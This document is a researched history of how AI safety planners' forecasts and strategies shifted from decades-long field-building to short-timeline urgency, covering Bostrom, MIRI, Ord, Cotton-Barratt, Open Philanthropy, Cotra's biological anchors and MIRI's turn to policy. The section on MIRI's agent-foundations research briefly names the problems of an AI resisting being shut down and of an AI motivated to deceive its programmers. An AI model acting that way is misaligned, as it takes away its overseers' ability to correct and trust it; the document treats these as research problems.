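# How AI safety strategy shifted from long-horizon field-building to short-timeline urgency

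## The 2010s: planning for a risk thought to be decades away

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues goals its makers never intended. What people in the field work on depends on their *AI timelines*, the probabilities they assign to AI reaching a given level of capability by different dates. Someone who expects forty years of warning can sensibly spend the first ten on *field-building*, which means recruiting and training people, founding institutes and raising money. Someone with *short timelines*, who thinks AI able to automate AI research or most skilled work is likely within a few years, has much less reason to start a doctoral programme.

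In the 2010s, most people working on AI safety expected advanced AI to be decades away. Between 2020 and 2025, many of them came to expect it within years, and they changed what they funded, what they researched and what they told newcomers to do. It is hard to tell how much of that change the new forecasts caused, partly because some planners in the 2010s had already worked out what to do if AI came early.

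The field was small. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on the institute, recounts that it closed in April 2024 after 19 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, worked on what its director Nate Soares called "technical problems of long-term AI safety". Both institutes had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most efficient ways to improve the world. So did Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

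### The dates people planned around

The most influential forecast came from a poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups of specialists about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), by which they meant a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. That is close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though a machine could clear the first bar and miss the second. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, on the assumption that science would carry on without major disruption. These were the medians:

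| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on one group. People who had attended the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies, and they were the most committed to building general AI and gave the earliest dates. The other three groups put even odds at 2048 or 2050. Answers also varied widely within each group. The mean answer to the 50% question was 2081, four decades after the median, because some respondents named very distant years. Another 4% ticked "never".

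In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reported these medians but thought a 10% chance of still having no HLMI by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. The record of earlier forecasts supported his doubt. Since the 1940s, forecasters had often placed human-level machines about twenty years ahead, so the expected date had receded by about a year every year. Bostrom himself thought HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some real chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

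### Bostrom's advice: build capacity and look for mistakes

*Superintelligence* mainly argues that a machine far beyond human ability in nearly every domain would be catastrophic by default, and that people should learn to control such a machine before anyone builds one. Bostrom put most of his practical advice in the last chapter, "Crunch time", which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015) summarises page by page.

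He started from the idea that a discovery mostly makes knowledge available sooner, since someone else would eventually have proved the same theorem. For much of mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer gains the world little, and later people or machines will be better equipped to find it. But the problem of controlling a superintelligence has to be solved before one is built. He concluded that effort should move to problems with a deadline, and within those to projects that look good across many scenarios and moral views and where extra work can make a large difference.

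Bostrom picked out two priorities. One was strategic analysis, especially the search for *crucial considerations*, ideas that could change one's view of a policy from helpful to harmful. The other was building capacity, meaning a group of capable people, including informed donors, who take the future seriously and are ready to act on new information. He also listed technical safety research, but as one of several further measures that might be cost-effective.

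He also proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found the principle hard to disagree with and hard to use, since Bostrom gave little insight into which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. The complaint is fair. But vague advice was also what one would expect from someone who could not see the threat clearly and thought there was probably time to see it better. In a later interview Bostrom told Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that the book had won the attention it was meant to win, and that the job now was to recruit very bright researchers to *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. (His view of timing has since moved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people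 now alive and argues that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.)

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought even this was premature. In an interview that Grace reproduced, he compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years off and that he did not know "how to productively work on that".

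### Why MIRI studied ideal agents

Ng's difficulty was real. Nobody knew how AGI would be built, so it was hard to see how to make it safe. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% chose artificial neural networks, and 33% chose methods that were still completely unknown.

MIRI responded by looking for the parts of the problem that would remain whatever the design. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained this approach with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the tree of every possible move and reply, then work backwards from the ends.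 No computer can build the whole tree, but once programmers had the idea, they knew what their practical shortcuts were approximating and could judge whether a shortcut was good. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar idealised solution for general intelligence. They used the name *agent foundations* for research into the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning agent would decide, learn and stay reliable.

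One of their open problems was that nobody had written down the correct learning problem for a reasoner that is part of the world it predicts. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff had defined an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from an environment, considers every computable process that could be producing the bits, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and predicts the next bit. But this predictor sits outside its environment, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside it. Another open problem was to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses an off switch, yet has no incentive to press the switch itself or to stop others from pressing it. Researchers had partial solutions, but none was satisfactory.

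Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that applied specifically to building safe systems. They also limited their choice to work that people could not safely hand over to AI. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but people could not trust an AI to design a fix for its own motive to deceive its programmers.

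Officially, the programme did not depend on long timelines. Soares and Fallenstein granted that smarter-than-human AI was "likely to be decades away", but they expected their results to help whether it came "in ten years or in one hundred years". *MIRI's Approach* likewise disclaimed any strong view on dates. But a theory that was relevant on any timeline might still not be ready in time. Shannon described his idealised chess player decades before machines beat the best humans, and a theory of ideal agents would need a similarly long period of engineering before it protected anyone. In practice, the plan was much more likely to work if timelines were long.

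A commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* made the related objection that safety theory and AI capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI partly hedged against this in July 2016 by announcing a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, in *New paper*. It said this agenda would take about half its research time. MIRI revised its plans again in 2017.

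### Ord: capacity first, research later

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, argued for the prevailing view in a 2014 essay on the timing of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent). He asked when each kind of work is most valuable.

His reason for waiting was *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, or how to address it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Her reasoning was sound, but she exposed herself to bad luck that she could have avoided by waiting. Considered alone, nearsightedness makes an hour of work more valuable the later it is done.

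Other effects favour early work. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early does more good than correcting it late, an effect Ord called course setting. Self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, brings benefits for more years if it comes first. He thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the movement had reached the people easiest to interest. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning stages that must follow one another, so extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last effect, and the business examples he knew suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

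Almost all of the loss from nearsightedness falls on specific research, because money, influence and committed people keep most of their value whatever form the threat takes. Ord used the survey medians of 2040 and 2050 to estimate that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. He judged that, at that distance, specific research done now could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times the value. He offered both figures as plausible magnitudes and did not derive them.

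Ord recommended a decade weighted towards "meta-level" work (course setting, self-improvement and growth), with more "object-level" work on the problem itself in the decades after. Career advice would change accordingly, from movement-building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical research. Ord did want some research early, but he valued it for its side effects. It could show whether the risk was credible and attract academics, and a movement with nothing concrete to show would be hard to sustain.

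This reasoning mistakenly treats a median as a schedule. A median of 2040 leaves half the probability before 2040, and a field that spends its first decade recruiting has little to offer if AI comes early. Ord recognized this after a colleague pointed it out, and he added a note to the essay saying that the effect could be large.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at roughly human-level AGI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at it arriving "later", in 20 to 70 years. He accepted that "later" was much more likely, and asked whether anything could outweigh that difference in likelihood.

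The main candidate was diminishing returns. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the effort the problem will ever get before the deadline. If AI comes soon, x is small because only people already at work can contribute, so an extra researcher-year helps more than it would if AI came later and decades of future researchers added to the total.

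In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work others do. The value of soon-work relative to later-work is then the product of three ratios: probability, nearsightedness and total resources. The second model goes to the other extreme. Work attracts more work, and effort on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, so anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher ever after. Under a logarithmic law that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. All that matters, besides probability, is how cheaply one can add 1%, which depends on how much work already exists. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for each ratio from researchers at FHI:

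| Ratio | What it compares | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Chance of facing the soon problem ÷ chance of facing the later one | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Nearsightedness | Relevance of a unit of today's work to the soon problem ÷ its relevance to the later one | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Resources | All work the later problem will receive ÷ all work the soon problem will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
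| Past work | Work already done on the later problem ÷ work already done on the soon one | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the sooner problem is worth about three times as much as one on the later problem. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so an extra unit on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much.

The two models disagree because the median guess for the probability ratio, 0.22, falls between their break-even points. With the other medians fixed, the first model favours soon-work whenever the ratio is above 1/15, and the second whenever it is above 1/3. Assuming AI arrives within 70 years, those break-even ratios correspond to about a 6% and a 25% chance that it arrives in the first 20, and the median guess corresponds to about 18%.

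These inputs were the guesses of a handful of colleagues in one institute, most of them made without discussion. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses together gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. The probability ratio is especially shaky, because the survey that Ord relied on implies a much higher one. Linear interpolation between the survey's combined medians for 10% and 50% gives about a 39% chance of HLMI by 2035 and a ratio of roughly 0.7. At that ratio, even the growth model favours soon-work by about two to one. This is only a rough check, because medians taken at separate percentiles do not make up any one person's forecast. One of the eight colleagues at FHI in 2015 gave a ratio of 1.7, meaning they thought AGI was more likely within 20 years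 than in the five decades after.

Even with this uncertainty, neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so a good opportunity in one is often better than an average opportunity in the other. Cotton-Barratt wanted a portfolio that combined direct research, based on a guess about what early AI would look like, with slower efforts meant mainly to draw in more people. He suspected that the field was neglecting the direct research because it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look like a waste afterwards. He also saw a risk that a large effort that seemed confident of early AI could look silly when nothing happened, and make it harder to win attention for the more likely case, that AI would come later.

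The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* records a grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to develop the modelling. The project summary still described such systems as probably many years away and not based on the architectures of the day. About a decade later, the research organisation Forethought returned to the same question of *leverage*, meaning how much an extra unit of work improves the outcome given a particular arrival date.

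### Open Philanthropy's bet

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, set out his forecast that year in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). The forecast was about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system need not match people at everything; one that greatly sped up science might be enough. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

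He put little weight on surveys, because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations about recent progress and remaining obstacles with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were friends he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he admitted the risk of an echo chamber.

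Without that 10% chance, Karnofsky would have kept AI as a focus area but given it lower priority. He had once thought that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that present-day safety research would probably be irrelevant, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that this objection is much weaker if one concentrates on the case where transformative AI comes within 20 years. Karnofsky called such a window "urgent" by a philanthropist's standards, since philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results.

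Yet he also thought transformative AI "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", and his methods were better suited to a late arrival. He argued that philanthropy is at its best when it gives steady support while fields and institutions grow. This is slow, and it means backing groups for their leadership and mission before they have immediate plans for impact. He wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks, even if the particular research he funded came to nothing. He planned fellowships and academic centres, and expected it could be a long time before he recommended large sums. Open Philanthropy thus decided how much AI mattered based on the chance of early arrival, but planned much of its work around the likelihood of a late one.

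Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasting evidence for Open Philanthropy, gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years for HLMI and confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten. Few people in the field would have found that range strange in 2016. The field generally expected decades of lead time, and most plans relied on it, but the assumption was never unanimous. The largest new funder had made AI risk a higher priority because of the chance that HLMI would arrive sooner.

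## 2017 to 2022: the evidence that shortened forecasts

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. A year later, senior staff at MIRI had concluded that early AGI was more likely than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists several reasons, including that talent and money were entering AI research and that leading groups now named AGI as their goal. AlphaGo mattered because DeepMind had built it by adding a great deal of computing power to existing techniques, and had run into "surprisingly few obstacles". If Go took no new conceptual breakthrough, other human skills might take fewer than MIRI had assumed.

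The revision was modest. Staff disagreed, and their pooled estimate still left a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But MIRI changed its plans in two ways in response. If AGI came early, few important new groups would have time to emerge, so MIRI focused its outreach on building closer ties with the existing leaders, especially OpenAI and DeepMind. Early AGI would also probably resemble the machine learning of the time, so MIRI shifted its research in that direction and began hiring software engineers to test ideas. MIRI said it had already been making both changes and was now moving faster. For instance, it had cut back its broad outreach in 2016, after researchers at the big laboratories published a list of concrete safety problems.

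Forecasts shortened in Oxford too. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, remembers a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", which began when a couple of leading safety researchers argued for AGI within five years. Ord asked eight FHI staff that year to plot their probabilities for AGI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, which Ord published in December 2025 in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Ord's own median was 2034, earlier than the survey medians of 2040 and 2050 on which he had based his case for patience in 2014.

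Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017. He described a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who sat alone reported it, while most who sat beside two impassive strangers did not. He thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and he expected no event to do the same for AGI. He also noted that even inventors misjudge their own work, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 when he thought powered flight was fifty years off. The essay is a good argument against waiting for a consensus, but the argument applies whenever AGI arrives, so it gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

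### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Better evidence came in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The researchers trained models of vastly different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data or computation. Details such as the number of layers mattered much less.

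For computation, when the researchers divided it well between model size and training, the curve was roughly

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the computation and C₀ a constant. Ten times more computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.67, an 11% improvement. Halving the loss takes about a million times more computation.

Those returns were poor, but it was new that they could be predicted. A third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had pointed to methods still unknown, and nobody can predict when those will be discovered. The scaling curve described an improvement that a company could buy, so the arrival date of advanced AI began to seem to depend on spending as well as insight.

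The curve did not show what a model with a lower loss could do. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, provided some evidence. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 the year before, and much the same design. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for. It added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a 13-billion-parameter version added even two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time. So a smooth fall in loss could bring a sudden gain in a particular skill. But the curve still did not show how much computation a machine would need to do science.

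### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount by comparison with biology. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) modeled when someone could afford to train a transformative AI. By "transformative" she meant AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years.

The method starts by estimating how much computation the brain does. Cotra explained to Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that her central estimate had each synapse firing about once a second and doing roughly one arithmetic operation (a FLOP) each time. That comes to about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, so she assumed a transformative model would need to be about ten times larger.

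She then asked how much computation it would take to train such a model. That depends on its *horizon*, meaning how long the model must work before it finds out whether it did well. If each lesson takes a second, training is far cheaper than if each takes a year. Cotra used three horizons and added three cruder comparisons:

| Anchor | Basis | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Weight |
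|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, lessons of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 3 years | 20% |
| Genome | Model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, lessons of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, lessons of weeks to years | 10^38 | 2 years | 15% |
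| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 2 years | 10% |

The FLOP figures are medians of very wide distributions. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

The other steps turn the requirement into a date by estimating how quickly better algorithms lower it, how quickly chips get cheaper, and how quickly companies increase their spending. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years. She put the most expensive training run of 2025 at $1 billion and assumed that this figure would double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly.

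The short-horizon anchor's compute requirement halves five times by 2035, from 10^31 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest budget is then $32 billion, which buys 2 × 10^29 FLOP at 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That falls just short of the requirement, but the largest budget buys enough compute within the following year. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, this happens in the later 2040s.

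According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the model's average over all the anchors gave a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own forecast was similar, at about 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050. She told Filan that people should have been very uncertain before her report and should remain so after it.

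### Cotra's revision

In August 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years, to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) also gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the threshold for transformative AI. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce the rest. If people alone needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up the work tenfold would cut that to one year. AI that only had to write and test code might also not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the short-horizon anchors, which required less computation, more plausible. She gave more weight to the possibility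 that language models scaled up to roughly brain size would suffice, and she allowed for AI speeding up research before it became transformative. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

Much of this change came from Cotra rethinking what transformative AI would require. She placed those reasons above two that came from watching AI systems improve. Those two, near the bottom of her list, were that deep learning had not stalled and that models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. GPT-3 and the scaling laws did much to persuade people that her general approach was sound, but they explain only part of the ten-year change in her forecast.

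One new finding pushed Cotra toward a later forecast instead. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the most efficient way to use computation was to train smaller models on more data than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. Cotra had based the size of the model in her forecast on the brain, so the finding meant that it would need more data. A commenter objected that a more efficient way to improve models could hardly be a reason to expect AI later. The objection seems right, and it exposes a weakness in tying the forecast to the size of a brain.

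The revision changed less in practice than a ten-year shift might suggest. Cotra wrote that, in principle, it called for moving money to AI from other risks such as engineered pandemics. But Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could evaluate. She expected the largest effect to be that she would be "more forceful and less sheepish" when recruiting people to work on safety.

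### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that estimating when AGI will arrive from the brain's computation was useless. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. A brain runs on about 20 watts, Yudkowsky pointed out, but nobody would infer that AGI arrives once computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount in one is a poor guide to the amount needed in the other. He also expected researchers to find a new approach long before the current one would produce AGI in the 2050s. When pressed on which way Cotra's forecast was wrong, he said its dates were too late.

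Karnofsky replied that the method was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If brute force would become affordable by a certain year, a cleverer approach could only bring the date forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wanted everyone to start from Cotra's framework. He put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky responded years later that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, the numbers come from intuition. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

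The record since 2020 supports parts of both positions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, found that Cotra had forecast growth in spending and the falling price of computation fairly well. Her large error was assuming, mainly from a study of image recognition, that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Computation and algorithms together improved by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 she had expected. In the short-horizon example, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, with no ceiling on the total gain, moves the crossing from about 2036 to about 2028.

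Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Yudkowsky was right that her projection into the 2050s was too late and that researchers would get there sooner. But as of early 2026, a post on Astral Codex Ten reported no sign of the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. Scaling, the approach Cotra had bet on, went faster than she forecast. Her method therefore looks more useful than he allowed, though a single outcome is weak evidence.

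### Despair about alignment

MIRI was also discouraged by its own research, reporting in December 2020 that it had made limited progress on the directions it started in 2017. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, using April Fools' Day as cover for an argument he plainly meant. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard to, so people should raise the odds of survival by whatever small amount they could and count each improvement as a gain in dignity.

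The post gave no date for AGI, though readers often took it as a sign of very short timelines. It claimed that no existing line of research would be ready in time, which someone who expected AGI in 2060 could also believe. Yudkowsky himself suspected that time was short, and in 2017 he had made a half-serious bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Yet in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten.

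Cotra shortened her forecast by a decade without becoming as pessimistic about alignment as MIRI. In her 2022 update, she wondered whether fairly limited AI systems could do a great deal of alignment research in the months before dangerous ones appeared. MIRI later turned from research to policy at least as much because of its pessimism about alignment as because of any timeline forecast.

### What Open Philanthropy believed before ChatGPT

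In December 2025 Yudkowsky reopened the argument, charging that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, had held bad beliefs about AI and let those beliefs control funding. His examples were Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at around 5%. He asked for evidence that people with earlier dates or higher estimates of risk had directed substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He explained in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that only opinions from before ChatGPT would count, because afterwards holding such views carried no penalty.

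Several people who knew the organisation replied under the LessWrong copy of the post. One, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's views in 2020. But he doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research, since funders tend to focus on scenarios where AI arrives early, in which their help matters most. Another commenter had the impression that most AI safety money went to scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than the ones Yudkowsky named. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 reasoning, which rested on the chance that AI would arrive early.

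Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said he had spent a lot of time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also conceded that his forecasts had changed a great deal. In 2021 he had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and he now gave it a more than 50% chance of arriving by about 2031.

These are recollections by people with reputations to defend, so what they said before the dispute carries more weight. In an interview with Filan around 2021, Cotra said that before her report, Open Philanthropy had been "interim betting on" the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. She expected that if she had found no plausible route to it within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have talked less about AI and moved towards slower projects, such as work with high-school students. This is good evidence that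 the possibility of early arrival influenced funding, even while the median forecast was in the 2050s.

The defence based on Tom Davidson's work is weaker. Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to about 2043. He published it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, but someone who helped build the model said a working version existed by December 2021. So Open Philanthropy had the argument before it became fashionable. But Yudkowsky's tests were grants and public support, and an unpublished spreadsheet provided neither.

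He has the better case on public promotion. Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast gave a median of 2050. Cotra had asked readers not to treat it as an "institutional view", but Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that the organisation had developed its forecasting reports to inform its grantmaking. Some of its advisers may also have kept earlier forecasts private. A commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 hosted by people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would draw more people into building AI.

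### Were the superforecasters further off?

Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. In reply, a commenter compared Cotra with the superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, who took part in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. He argued that if the superforecasters had been leaning towards Open Philanthropy's views, they would have predicted faster progress than they did. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected this to reach $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050.

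Hadshar and the tournament's organisers compared the two sets of numbers in detail in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was already too low by 2023. A Metaculus forecasting question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, has since resolved at $178 million for one of the years it covers, five times the superforecasters' figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such costs, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 cost about $490 million, more than the superforecasters had expected for 2050. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice too high, though she had become less confident in it by 2022. The commenter's claim holds up, since both forecasts were wrong but the superforecasters' were much further off.

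It holds only for spending, however. The superforecasters expected algorithmic progress to halve the computation needed for a task every 1.6 years. Cotra expected each halving to take 2 to 3.5 years, and Epoch later estimated about nine months. The superforecasters were answering a narrower question about image recognition, but they came closer than Cotra on the input that contributed most to the error in her forecast. Even so, Hadshar found that putting their numbers into Cotra's model moved its median to about 2090.

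Open Philanthropy expected faster progress than most outside forecasters but still underestimated it. That counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy simply absorbed respectable opinion, but it does not show whether social pressure made Cotra's dates later than they would otherwise have been. In 2022 she described a pressure against large revisions, which would make her earlier estimate look unreasonable, and a pressure toward short timelines, which nearly everyone she knew already believed in. Published forecasts also cannot show whether applicants shaped their proposals to suit the funder. Answering that would require the applications and the reasoning behind individual grants.

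## 2023 to 2025: what organisations and funders changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Over the next three years, many safety organisations rewrote their plans, for several reasons. The one usually given is that AGI had come to seem near, which favours work that produces results quickly. Some people wanted to delay AGI because they thought researchers would not solve alignment in time. Others turned to policy because they thought governments had begun to listen, which is a reason to work on policy even for someone who expects AGI in 2060.

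In the 2010s safety groups had mostly addressed researchers and donors, but in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute appealed to the general public. Its open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Akhil (2023) sent the letter to the more than 25,000 subscribers of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easier for people building AGI to sign.

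### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI had spent most of its time on alignment research and on talking to people who might do it. In 2023 it decided to continue research but give priority to policy and public communication. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the change in January 2024. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless or malicious hands. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

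Bourgon gave all three reasons in the announcement, but they do not explain the change equally well. MIRI's staff already had fairly short timelines. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person forecasting 52 years. GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic, but they had not been counting on having decades. Their pessimism about alignment was not new either. MIRI had given up on its main research push in 2020 and spent two years looking for another plan. It had not turned to governments during that time, because an enforceable halt looked even harder to get than a technical solution.

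MIRI found a new audience in 2023. Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. In December Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI wanted an alternative to research because it was pessimistic, and this reception explains both its choice of policy and the timing.

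MIRI was still not optimistic. It called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was worse. It also continued some technical work. Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, reported that a new team of two would study the technical side of AI regulation and that MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of 2024.

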